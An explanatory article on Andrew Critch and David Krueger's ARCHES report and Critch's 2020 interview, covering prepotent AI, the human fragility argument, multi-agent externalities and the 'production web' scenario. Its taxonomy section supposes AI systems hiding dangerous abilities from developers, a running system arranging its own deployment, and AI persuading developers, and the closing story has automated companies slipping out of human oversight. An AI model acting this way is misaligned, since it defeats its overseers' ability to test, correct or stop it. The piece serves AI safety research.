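# Andrew Critch on prepotent AI and how many interacting AI systems could cause human extinction (2020)

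## The 2020 interview and the report behind it

In September 2020 the artificial intelligence (AI) researcher Andrew Critch gave a long podcast interview about how AI could cause human extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a technical report Critch had written with David Krueger, prompted the interview. The report introduced the term "prepotent AI" for AI that would transform the Earth on a huge scale and that humans could not stop. In the interview Critch added that he thought extinction was more likely to come from the side effects of many AI systems serving many people than from one system that disobeys its user.

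Critch, a mathematician by training, was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Krueger was at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montréal, and has since founded the organization Evitable, according to an interview in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* The report took Critch about two years. Its acknowledgments list eighteen people Critch had talked with about AI and extinction for at least three hours at a stretch, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020, in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"*, and the full text is dated 11 June.

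Most of ARCHES is a catalog of 29 directions for technical AI research. The first, transparency and explainability, covers tools for inspecting an AI system's inner workings and explaining its decisions. The last is a search for "human-compatible equilibria", economic and social roles in which nobody gains much by replacing a human with a machine. For each direction, Critch and Krueger gave an analogy from ordinary life (usually a company with employees called Alice and Bob), a scenario in which the research might help prevent extinction, some existing work to build on, and ways the research could backfire. Transparency tools, for example, might let engineers build far more complex systems than they could otherwise manage, and then fail on the most powerful of those systems. Critch and Krueger kept directions that carried such dangers, remarking that the document would have been very empty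 without them.

Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES for AI researchers who already had some interest in the survival of humanity and wanted to know what technical problems it might raise. Because of that audience, they needed to assume only that extinction through AI is physically possible, very important if it happens, and plausible within a century. They stated in the preface that they were not trying to show that catastrophe is likely. They also declined to argue that preventing extinction outranks every other ethical concern, or that any of the 29 directions deserves priority over the rest.

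Critch and Krueger argued that if humanity dies out in the next hundred years, human activity will almost certainly be the cause, because nature has not changed much in the past 10,000 years and has not killed off the species in that time. A rough calculation using Laplace's rule of succession supports this part of the premise. If an event has never occurred in *n* trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that it occurs in the next one. With *n* = 100 centuries, the probability is 1/102, or just under 1%, and counting the whole history of *Homo sapiens* would make it much smaller. The calculation covers only natural causes, so it doesn't show how large the human-made risk is, or how much of that risk comes from AI rather than engineered diseases or nuclear war. Critch's own estimates are in other writings.

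Critch and Krueger also suggested reasons why they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed extinction through AI at length. Computer scientists, they wrote, had no habit of publishing on the possible harms of their inventions. Science fiction had made the subject of AI extinction popular before scholars took it up, which put some academics off. Most of the relevant technical work also applies to smaller, more concrete problems, so researchers naturally use those problems to explain it. Critch and Krueger saw this overlap as an advantage because it gives people with different worries something to work on together. On a web page about the report, Critch described it as "very far from an authoritative or final statement" on how to achieve existential safety.

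### The interview

The Future of Life Institute released the interview on its AI Alignment Podcast, hosted by Lucas Perry, on 16 September 2020 as *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Stuart Russell had been a guest on the podcast the year before.

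The interview runs to nearly two hours. According to the timestamps that the Future of Life Institute published with it, Critch and Perry spend the first quarter of an hour on the reasons for writing ARCHES, the attitude of mainstream computer scientists to extinction risk, and the earlier literature. They turn to the difference between safety and existential safety at 16:05, and to the claim about side effects at 24:27. The longest block starts at 33:17 and spends more than eighteen minutes on research that companies may have no commercial reason to do. They don't reach prepotent AI, the concept that takes up much of the early part of the report, until 53:42. The second hour follows the report more closely, covering its arguments about human frailty and delegation to many AI systems, then its list of ways a fatal system might come into use.

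### Safety and existential safety

Critch complained about the phrase "AI safety" in a passage that the blog post *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* reproduces at length. Around 2015 and 2016, two documents made safety a normal subject for AI researchers: a statement of research priorities by Russell and others, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which dealt with accidents in machine learning systems. Critch called this a huge accomplishment, because until 2018 or so it was hard to talk about negative outcomes at all. But people concerned about human extinction then began using "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. Critch was not sure that this had been a mistake at the time, but by 2020 it had become a problem. Critch had many times heard people say things like "self driving car navigation is not really AI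 safety", even though keeping an AI-driven car from crashing is clearly a safety problem.

The review of earlier research agendas in ARCHES gives this history some support. Critch and Krueger examined five agendas, published between 2014 and 2018, and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. Yet one warned that powerful AI could "cause catastrophic damage" and cited a well-known paper on AI as a global risk, and another cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in its introduction. This is roughly what one would expect if the researchers had extinction in mind and preferred not to dwell on it, though it doesn't prove that they did. Amodei and colleagues explained their silence differently, saying that one can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Critch and Krueger agreed, and thought "AI safety" ought to cover any safety issue that arises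 from the use of AI, large or small.

The distinction also concerns how the harm is spread over space and time, not just its size. In the interview, Critch said that safety usually means minimizing acute risks, in which something bad happens at a particular place and moment and engineers try to prevent it. Extinction need not happen that way, since many ways of ruining the Earth would take years, with no single moment like a car crash. Such a process is acute only on a geological time scale, where an observer comparing the planet a century before with the planet a century after would see a sudden change.

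People often treat the prevention of slow, collective harm as a matter of ethics. Critch uses "ethics" more narrowly than philosophers do, to mean practical principles that let many agents work together without making things worse for one another. For Critch, existential safety resembles safety because there is one terrible outcome to avoid, and it resembles ethics because many parties with different goals may interfere with each other.

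Critch described the result as a diagram with three nodes, in which present-day AI safety and present-day AI ethics both feed into existential safety. ARCHES gives a fuller version in three propositions. First, the AI systems of 2020 did not pose existential risks, because their abilities and the scope of their use were too limited. Second, they did raise safety problems, and some of the solutions might carry over to more powerful systems. Third, they also raised problems that most people would not call safety problems, such as fairness and accountability, and these could become matters of survival once AI had enough influence over the world, much as a badly governed institution can become a danger to the public.

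The second proposition includes a warning that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on stronger ones may do harm by giving people a false sense of security. Progress in present-day safety therefore does not automatically lead to existential safety, and Critch and Krueger treated the question of which techniques will generalize as a research problem in its own right.

Critch compared humanity to a car to show what the two kinds of safety have in common. An engineer can describe a car by its state, a set of quantities such as position, speed and engine temperature. In some states the car is on the road and not overheating, and a safe driving system must keep it within that region. The world also has a state, made up of vastly more quantities, and humans exist in only some of its possible states. If *S* is the set of states in which humans exist and *x*(*t*) is the state of the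 world at time *t*, then existential safety means keeping *x*(*t*) inside *S*. Mathematically, both are problems of keeping a system within boundaries as it changes over time.

The comparison is a good reply to people who think that driving has nothing to do with survival, but it is less helpful as a guide to method. Engineers know fairly well where the edge of the road is, and they can crash many test cars. Nobody knows all the conditions under which humanity survives, and Critch and Krueger pointed out that people cannot learn from a mistake that ends in extinction and correct it later. A car also has one driver, or one driving system, while no single person or system controls the world.

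Cars do illustrate that last difficulty when there is more than one of them. The self-driving car industry is the main practical example in the part of ARCHES on teaching AI systems to respect a social contract. When two self-driving cars meet, at least four parties are involved, since each car must respect the other vehicle and still protect its own passenger well enough to keep that passenger as a customer. Manufacturers also have to prevent cars that each drive well from causing traffic jams together. Critch and Krueger hoped that solutions to these problems would suggest principles for introducing autonomous systems into society gradually and safely. ARCHES therefore treats self-driving cars as a testing ground for existential safety, although some researchers had declared them to be outside AI safety.

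### Two meanings of "existential risk"

"Existential risk" is also ambiguous. Bostrom, who did most to popularize the term, applies it to any event that would permanently and drastically reduce the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth. This includes extinction, but also futures where humans survive, such as permanent stagnation, in which civilization never reaches technological maturity, and flawed realization, in which it does so in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. Critch prefers to reserve "existential risk" for extinction, and ARCHES follows that usage.

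The main reason is that people can agree on what extinction is. Thoughtful people may never agree on whether some other future is as bad as extinction, or worse, and Critch did not want those working on the other bad futures to split over that question. In the interview, Critch suggested a separate name for these futures, "societal-scale risks". Critch and Krueger made the same point about "beneficial" AI, a goal closely associated with Russell and CHAI. To prove that an AI system benefits humanity, people must first agree on what benefiting humanity means, which is hard because their preferences are vague, changeable and in conflict. Rohin Shah, who summarized the report for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest, highlighted the point that some ways of working against extinction don't require defining what is beneficial.

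This agreement is harder to apply if digital copies of human minds replace all the humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such a replacement in 1988, and the economist Robin Hanson has imagined an economy in which such copies do most of the work. If the copies carry on after the last biological human is gone, someone who counts members of the species will say that humanity is extinct, while someone who identifies people with their memories and character may say that it has survived in digital form. Critch and Krueger left the question open. They suspected that the answer makes little difference to most present-day approaches to existential safety, but allowed that it could become important later.

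ARCHES elsewhere distinguishes extinction that humanity could have prevented at every point along the way from extinction that it could not, and is mainly concerned with the second, involuntary kind. This distinction resolves part of the difficulty. If people choose to become digital and remain free to stop at any time, the outcome falls outside that concern, whatever one calls it. The case is harder if people have no real choice, for instance because those who refuse can no longer earn a living. The narrow definition doesn't produce agreement about that case. Bostrom's wider definition does no better, because the answer then depends on whether the copies are conscious and how good their future is, which are harder questions than whether any humans are left. The example is therefore consistent with Critch's claim, which was only that extinction is *easier* to agree on.

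A drawback of the narrow sense is that a permanent worldwide tyranny would not count as an existential catastrophe, however miserable the people under it. Critch seems to have been drawn to a broader definition, because on 19 November 2020, two months after the interview, Critch defined AI existential safety in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* as preventing risks "comparable to or greater than human extinction in terms of their moral significance". Critch described this as a bit more general than the definition in ARCHES and fairly consistent with Bostrom's usage. It also reopens the question of which futures are as bad as extinction, which the earlier definition had avoided.

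### Alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values or intentions of those it serves. Some researchers ask only that the system *try* to do what a person or institution wants (intent alignment), while others ask that it succeed (impact alignment). Alignment can involve more than one user, but most research has dealt with a single system and a single person or organization.

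Several online forums used "alignment", "AI safety" and "AI existential safety" almost interchangeably. Critch thought this was a mistake, at least for people choosing technical work with human survival in mind. In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger called alignment the first and simplest prerequisite for safely bringing highly intelligent AI systems into human society. But a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm other people, just as a car can get its driver to work on time while polluting the air everyone else breathes.

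## Prepotent AI and the argument from human fragility

People could end traffic pollution if they all agreed to stop driving. Critch and Krueger wanted a term for AI whose effects humanity could not end in this way, and they chose "prepotent", a rare English word meaning very powerful or predominant. In ARCHES, an AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, which is currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

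1. *At least as impactful as humanity.* The effects would be at least as significant as all the changes that humans have made to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. *Unstoppable to humanity.* No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that it should end.

The clause about agreement makes unstoppability a very hard condition to meet. Governments have failed to halt climate change partly because they disagree about who should bear the cost, and a united humanity could do much more. If nations failed to regulate an AI industry for the same reason, that industry would not yet be prepotent. But AI is still prepotent if people can influence the transformation it causes but cannot halt it, because Critch and Krueger do not count altering the nature of a transformation as stopping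 it.

Critch and Krueger define "AI system" broadly, as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. Thousands of programs owned by rival companies could therefore be prepotent together even if no single program is. Prepotence also depends on humanity's strength, so a system could become prepotent without changing, for example if a war left people too weak to resist it.

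### Transformative AI and superintelligence

The impact condition roughly matches "transformative AI", the funding organization Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People might still be able to withdraw transformative AI if they disliked the results, but prepotent AI is the kind they could not withdraw.

Critch and Krueger avoided starting from superintelligence because they wanted to make fewer assumptions, so that their reasoning would also cover tools, markets of interacting programs and other things without unified goals. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that it would probably be unstoppable. The arguments for this seem to assume that the AI behaves roughly like a rational agent. One such argument is the thesis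 that agents with very different goals will all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

CHAI described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come earlier. This makes sense as a claim about the abilities required, since a system might overpower humanity without excelling at everything. But by definition, neither property implies the other. A superintelligent system that only answered mathematics questions in a sealed laboratory would not transform the world, so it would not be prepotent.

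Prepotence is hard to test for safely. Researchers can test how well a system writes or programs, but whether it is unstoppable depends on how the rest of the world would respond, and the most direct test is to deploy it and try to stop it. ARCHES therefore includes unrecognized prepotence as one way a fatal system might come into use.

### Capabilities that might be enough

Critch and Krueger thought prepotent AI is probably physically possible, since there is no reason to think evolution produced the species with the greatest possible control over its surroundings. They described three capabilities, any one of which might make a system prepotent.

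An AI system has technological autonomy if it can outperform the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined in new, independent research. Such a system might build prepotent AI if directed to. It might also become prepotent itself by expanding its scientific activities in the physical world until humans could not compete, much as other animals have been unable to resist the growth of human industry.

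AI systems are dangerous if they copy themselves and consume the Earth's resources faster than civilization can respond. A virus can kill a large animal this way, by taking its cells apart for material to make more viruses. The virus only has to overwhelm or get around the immune system, a narrow task that doesn't require outthinking the host. The host's death is a side effect of the copying. By analogy, general intelligence doesn't guarantee safety from something much simpler. The analogy is little help in estimating how often this would happen, since most infected animals recover.

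Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, whether suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger's example is the Holocaust, which they attributed in large part to the influential language of one person, evidently Adolf Hitler, at a time of political unrest. The example is good evidence that words can lead to mass killing, but weaker evidence that an AI with this skill would be unstoppable, because other countries eventually defeated Nazi Germany.

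The worry is much older than the term. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Presumably the owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but learned too late that it was necessary. A fast enough machine could be unstoppable in the same way, even if it had no ability to resist being turned off.

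### From transformative to unsurvivable

Prepotent AI is not harmful by definition. Critch and Krueger call it misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, if it is unsurvivable, meaning that its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. The threshold is extinction, as in Critch's narrow sense of existential risk, so even a system that obeyed its owner perfectly would be MPAI if the consequences killed everyone.

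The definition does not specify what it means to "bring about" such conditions. If system A builds system B, and B makes the Earth uninhabitable, it is unclear whether A is also MPAI. Critch and Krueger noted that anyone making a scientific claim about a system's safety would have to settle this question.

They treat every unsurvivable system as prepotent, presumably because humans could not reverse their own extinction, and because the loss of the species would be at least as great a change as anything it has done. All MPAI is therefore prepotent, and all prepotent AI is transformative, so the corresponding events can happen in only one order:

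*T*(transformative) ≤ *T*(prepotent) ≤ *T*(MPAI)

Each *T* is the time when AI of that kind is first in use, either because people deploy a new system or because a system already in use changes. Two or all three of these times may coincide.

Once transformative AI is in use, it will change the world enormously, but people may still be able to stop or undo the change. After AI becomes prepotent, they can no longer do so, although they may have some ability to steer the change. After it becomes MPAI, nobody can prevent extinction. The deaths might come much later, so people could pass this last point without noticing.

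ARCHES also describes "extinctive" AI, a wider category than MPAI that includes extinction people remained able to prevent. For example, machines might permanently take over the economy but always leave people enough land and food, while people gradually stop having children. Humans would go extinct, but the machines would not be MPAI because the Earth would never have become unsurvivable. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that such cases could be very important but set them aside, partly because they suspected that prepotent AI would be unsurvivable by default, which would make the distinction less useful.

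### The human fragility argument

Their reason for this suspicion is the Human Fragility Argument. (In the interview Critch called it "human frailty". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) uses the name "Argument from Human Frailty" for a different argument, which sceptics make against the focus on AI extinction.) It has three premises:

1. Most possible future states of the Earth would be unsurvivable to humans.
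2. Prepotent AI would change the Earth globally, and humans could not stop or reverse the change.
3. Without deliberate effort to make the AI safe, the resulting state is unlikely to be one that humans can survive.

Deploying prepotent AI without such effort would therefore probably lead to extinction. The premise about global, irreversible change follows from the definition of prepotence, so the dispute is about the other two premises.

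Humans need oxygen, liquid water and complex digestible food. Air pressure, temperature and radiation must also stay within certain limits, and the air and water must be free of many poisons. Machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where humans would need machines to stay alive. AI systems themselves might therefore have little need to keep the Earth as it is.

Critch and Krueger accepted that any particular path to extinction is unlikely. They argued that *some* path is much more likely, because there are so many conditions to violate. The following numbers are only an illustration and do not come from ARCHES. Suppose that human survival depends on 20 conditions, that a prepotent AI has a 5% chance of violating each one, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that every condition holds is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one fails is

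1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

This result depends heavily on the conditions failing independently. If all the conditions always fail together, the chance of at least one failure is 5%. If they form four independent groups of five, and the conditions within each group always fail together, the chance is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. If no two conditions ever fail together, the chances add up to 100%. Some positive correlation is realistic, since a large rise in temperature would also affect water and food, so 64% is probably too high for these inputs.

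But the risk grows over time. Critch and Krueger expected changes to compound, and by definition nobody could halt them. If the 5% chance applies separately in each century, even perfectly correlated conditions have about a 40% chance of failing within ten centuries.

### How fragile humans are

The claim that most states of the Earth are unsurvivable is hard to make precise, because it depends on how one counts states. Countless states differ only in ways that don't matter to anyone, such as the arrangement of rocks on the sea floor. Critch and Krueger compared the result of an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would almost certainly be deadly. But AI would start from the present Earth, and most small changes to it are harmless. Humanity has also survived the large changes it has already made. The claim is more convincing for changes that keep accumulating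 without anyone steering them toward human needs.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) contains a similar step in an argument about arbitrarily powerful optimization, in which an AI system pursues a goal without limit. Humans depend on their bodies and their environment, so a large enough disruption of the world would kill them, directly or indirectly. The paper distinguishes this from a prediction that extinction will happen. It also points out that the present environment is very far from its disordered default state, which supports the view that large undirected changes would tend to make the Earth less suitable for humans. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, gives more direct evidence from the Earth's history, reporting that past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

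Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, described humans as more resilient in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team tested the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, looking at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads were detonated. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might come close to 100% lethality, but AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

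The team thinks ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. That is less than the mass of plastic humans produce each year, and factories can already make such gases at industrial scale. So at least one state of the world that humans could not survive is physically fairly close to the present one, even though nobody is trying to reach it.

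Vermeer also wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. AI would need an objective of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to carry on without humans. The need for a lethal objective conflicts with the fragility argument, in which extinction is a side effect. They differ partly because Vermeer's team considered a world where people would notice and resist, while the fragility argument begins after resistance has stopped working. The RAND analysis is therefore better evidence that it would be hard for AI to become prepotent than that prepotent AI would be safe. But the ability to carry on without humans matters in both cases, because AI systems that still depend on human workers could not continue transforming the Earth after killing them.

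### Whether effort would be enough

The remaining premise concerns what happens without deliberate effort, but engineers do not pick AI systems at random. They choose designs, test them and try to sell products that people want. Critch and Krueger conceded this, writing that the chance of extinction depends on the distribution from which the prepotent technology is drawn, which in turn depends on how much effort humanity puts into coordinated safety work. If that work reduced the chance of violating each condition in the earlier illustration from 5% to 0.1%, the chance of violating at least one would fall from 64% to about 2%.

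So the argument describes what would happen by default, and doesn't give the probability that an actual prepotent system would kill everyone. Critch and Krueger thought that a research community deeply engaged with the problem might be able to hand over control of the Earth while keeping it survivable. They declined to estimate whether less care would be enough. Even careful developers will base their safety measures on false assumptions if they don't realize that their system is prepotent, and a prepotent collection of separate systems may have no developer responsible for the whole.

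ARCHES cites two lines of research with opposing implications. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that people should expect serious failures in systems that are complex and so tightly coupled that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. If AI turns the whole world into such a system, catastrophe would be the expected result by his argument. Research on high-reliability organizations, by contrast, suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident.

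Even the encouraging precedent is only partly reassuring, because prepotent AI would have to remain safe indefinitely. An organization with a 0.1% chance of disaster each year has a 95% chance of avoiding one for 50 years, but only a 37% chance over 1,000 years. Outsiders can also close a power station or ground an airline after a near miss, but they could not shut down a prepotent AI. Any improvements would have to come through whatever influence people still had over the system.

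### The case against an unstoppable protector

One proposal is to build a powerful AI system that protects humanity, for instance from other AI, and that humans cannot switch off. Such a system would be prepotent if its effects on the Earth were large enough. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Critch objected in the interview that if people deploy a misaligned system they cannot control, they will certainly die. Critch preferred that humans always keep control of the AI they deploy.

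*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* reproduces a passage in which Critch's practical conclusion from human frailty is "don't make prepotent AI". As Critch put it, people who lose control of the knobs risk having them set wrong. Critch separated control from alignment because one can imagine a powerful system that looks after a person without letting that person control it.

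The objection relies on the fact that people can correct mistakes in a system they control but not in one they can't stop. This does not show that an unstoppable protector would always be the more dangerous choice. Suppose the protector has a probability *q* of causing extinction, and that without it humanity has a probability *r* of dying out from something the protector would have prevented. If only survival matters, building the protector makes sense when *q* is smaller than *r*. Someone who expects other developers to deploy MPAI anyway will think *r* is high and may accept the risk. But nobody has the rigorous theory of human safety that Critch and Krueger thought necessary for judging *q*, and the protector's developers would have strong reasons to underestimate *q*.

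Critch and Krueger asked why people should take this risk when they could build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent. But a developer who avoids building prepotent AI does not prevent others from building it. A permanent worldwide ban would need reliable enforcement, and if AI systems did the enforcing, people would have to make them hard to evade but still possible to stop.

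## How many people and many AI systems could bring about extinction

A ban on prepotent AI would have to bind many developers at once, each with its own customers and goals. Critch and Krueger described such situations in terms of delegation, in which people hand a task to one or more AI systems. They named four kinds by how many people and how many systems take part, always counting the people first:

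- *Single/single*: one person delegates to one system, such as a personal assistant.
- *Single/multi*: one person delegates to several systems, such as a fleet of delivery robots.
- *Multi/single*: several people delegate to one system, such as a program that controls a town's traffic lights.
- *Multi/multi*: several people delegate to several systems, as when many investors use trading programs in the same market.

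The "single" person can also be a company or other institution, if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger left open how to tell when an institution is that united.

What alignment means is fairly clear with one person and one system, but much less clear with many people. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* quotes a passage of the interview in which Critch imagined many machines serving many people, some of whom are quickly getting rich while others are quickly getting poor. The machines are aligned with some of these people. Critch thought that whether this counts as alignment was an important debate, but people can ask whether AI led to human extinction without settling it. It is also unclear whether a set of systems counts as aligned if each serves its own user, or only if their combined behavior is good.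 Critch's argument about extinction depends on the possibility that every system serves its own user and their combined behavior is still fatal.

### From one system to many

One might hope to avoid the problem by having only one powerful AI system with one owner. Critch and Krueger thought that four pressures would make this arrangement unstable:

1. Outsiders would want to own the system or share control of it, because it could affect them so much.
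2. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had not expected to succeed and so had never discussed the matter.
3. The owners could make money by copying the system and selling the copies.
4. Rival research groups would see what the system could do and try to replicate it, for profit or out of intellectual interest.

Outsiders and quarreling creators increase the number of people involved, and sales and imitation increase the number of systems. Critch and Krueger concluded that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to a single powerful system, incentives will probably exist for more people to share control of it, for others to replicate it, or both. They called this the multiplicity thesis. Since the thesis is about incentives, it doesn't rule out a government keeping a system secret, or a first owner using the system to stop imitators.

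If the incentives prevail, people will have little time between learning to direct one powerful system and having to manage many. Critch and Krueger gave historical examples for and against the hope that people would cope. In favor, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of ozone-destroying chemicals called CFCs, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, in 1987. Against it, competing investors' trading algorithms produced the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and military leaders in the First World War had not worked out how to fight with machine guns and mustard gas. Speed is an important difference between these cases, because governments had years to agree on a treaty about CFCs and nobody can negotiate one during a crash that takes minutes.

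Critch and Krueger also asked readers to imagine that in ten years, half of all people could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. They did not predict whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. They concluded that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before society urgently needs the results.

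### Side effects that nobody wants

An externality is a harm that falls on people who did not choose the action that caused it. Critch's example in the interview was pollution, where drivers get the whole benefit of a trip but bear only a tiny part of the harm.

To use invented figures, suppose that each of 1,000 companies can earn $10 million by using an AI system that causes $50 million of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000. Each company bears only $50,000 of the damage it causes, so using the system leaves it $9.95 million better off, whatever the others do. But if they all use their systems, each earns $10 million and suffers $50 million of damage. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its company wants. In the version of this argument that leads to extinction, the damage is to things that everyone needs to stay alive.

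But every company in the example would gain from an enforceable agreement to hold back, and a good AI adviser would point this out. The argument must therefore also assume that the parties fail to make or enforce such an agreement. The Montreal Protocol is evidence that parties sometimes manage to do both.

Critch's example of a medical bill suggests one reason they might fail. A patient gets a huge bill because nobody filled out the necessary authorization forms. The patient could have checked, and the doctor's office could have sent the right forms or warned that the authorization was missing. Because so many people share the blame, preventing the mistake is nobody's job. Unlike in the case of drivers, the harm can happen even if none of these people gains from it. An AI disaster could therefore happen even where the parties' interests don't conflict, if each assumes someone else is watching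 for it.

### How fatal AI might come into use

Critch and Krueger sorted the ways in which MPAI, the kind of AI that humans can neither stop nor survive, could come into use. Their classification uses four questions about the developers, which one asks in order, stopping at the first "yes":

1. Was there no single team mainly responsible for developing the technology? If so, this is *uncoordinated development* (type 1a).
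2. Did the team fail to recognize beforehand that the technology was or would become prepotent? If so, this is *unrecognized prepotence* (type 1b).
3. Did the team fail to recognize beforehand that it was or would become misaligned? If so, this is *unrecognized misalignment* (type 1c).
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? If so, this is *involuntary deployment* (type 1d).

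If every answer is "no", the case is *voluntary deployment* (type 1e).

Uncoordinated development is the type most closely connected to externalities. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A deploys a powerful AI system to manage an online platform for machine learning development. The system lacks some key cognitive ability, so it is not prepotent. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent. Nobody has made a coordinated effort to keep the resulting system safe for humanity, so by the fragility argument it is relatively likely to be fatal. Some members of both groups might foresee this, but each group has its own reasons to continue with its product. Critch and Krueger compared the groups to countries that keep emitting carbon, and called the build-up of dangerous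 ingredients "AI pollution".

One could also hold Group A mainly responsible, because it deployed a system that can upgrade itself with whatever it finds. The same events would then be a case of unrecognized prepotence. Either way, the example shows a weakness in testing one product at a time, since Group A could test its system thoroughly and still miss a danger that depends on something Group B has not yet released. Critch and Krueger recommended assessing whether publicly available algorithms and hardware could combine to produce MPAI.

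If a single team is responsible, it may not realize its system is prepotent because the system's behavior doesn't reveal its abilities. This can happen without any intention to deceive. If developers reject every system that displays a dangerous ability, some of the systems they keep may have the ability without displaying it. A team might also knowingly build a prepotent system for a good purpose and overestimate how well it has aligned the system.

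Involuntary deployment covers accidental releases, thefts by hackers or soldiers, and cases where a running system develops the goal of being deployed and finds a way to achieve it. Voluntary deployment might come from people who don't care whether humanity survives, or from a military or terrorist group that hopes to threaten its enemies. Developers who would normally care might also choose deployment if another person or an AI system persuades them with confusing moral arguments.

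### Social conditions behind the danger

Critch and Krueger also described four social conditions that make these events more likely: unsafe development races (type 2a), economic displacement of humans (2b), human enfeeblement (2c), and impaired discussion of existential safety (2d). They did not claim that the list was complete.

In a race, two teams each hope to gain wealth or power by deploying the more successful system. Both may understand the danger and still move resources away from safety. Haste also makes it harder to secure a system against theft or accidental release. The obvious remedy is to slow down together, but competition law may hinder this. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, covers a case that subscribers to the four companies' AI services filed in California on 18 September 2026. Six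 days earlier, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, had published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down for safety. Leading figures at the other three companies publicly agreed the same day.

The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but senior employees of several leading AI companies had signed a statement in July acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and wanted the US government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. The suit's claims are unproven, and public expressions of support fall far short of an enforceable deal. Still, the threat of such suits could discourage companies from making the agreements that would end a race.

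Enfeeblement could follow if machines do most human work. People might become weaker in body and mind, and then mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherit. Critch and Krueger suggested tracking measures such as attention span, literacy and working memory to detect a decline. Public discussion could deteriorate if too many false alarms make people stop listening, if opinions about AI extinction become a matter of party loyalty, or if researchers stop sharing ideas they consider dangerous to spread. Enfeeblement and poor discussion would cause harm mainly by making other mistakes more likely.

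Economic displacement could lead to extinction more directly. Critch and Krueger imagined idealistic people setting up autonomous corporations to make industries such as finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Other autonomous corporations might take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, until together they could sustain and expand an economy without humans. People would then have nothing to offer the corporations, and so no bargaining power over the corporations' use of resources or their waste.

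### The production web

In March 2021 Critch told this scenario as a story in a blog post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story begins when technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Businesses that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading with one another in materials, construction and utilities, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can operate without input from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all of the companies' human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

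The companies sell people so many goods at such low prices that it is hard to argue in court that they are doing harm. They also switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose track of the companies' activities. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, it is too late to stop the companies. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humans die.

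Critch attributed this outcome to a "robust agent-agnostic process". Such a process is robust because it continues after someone interferes with one of the participants, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out which step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people can lead. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch therefore thought that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies might not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level.

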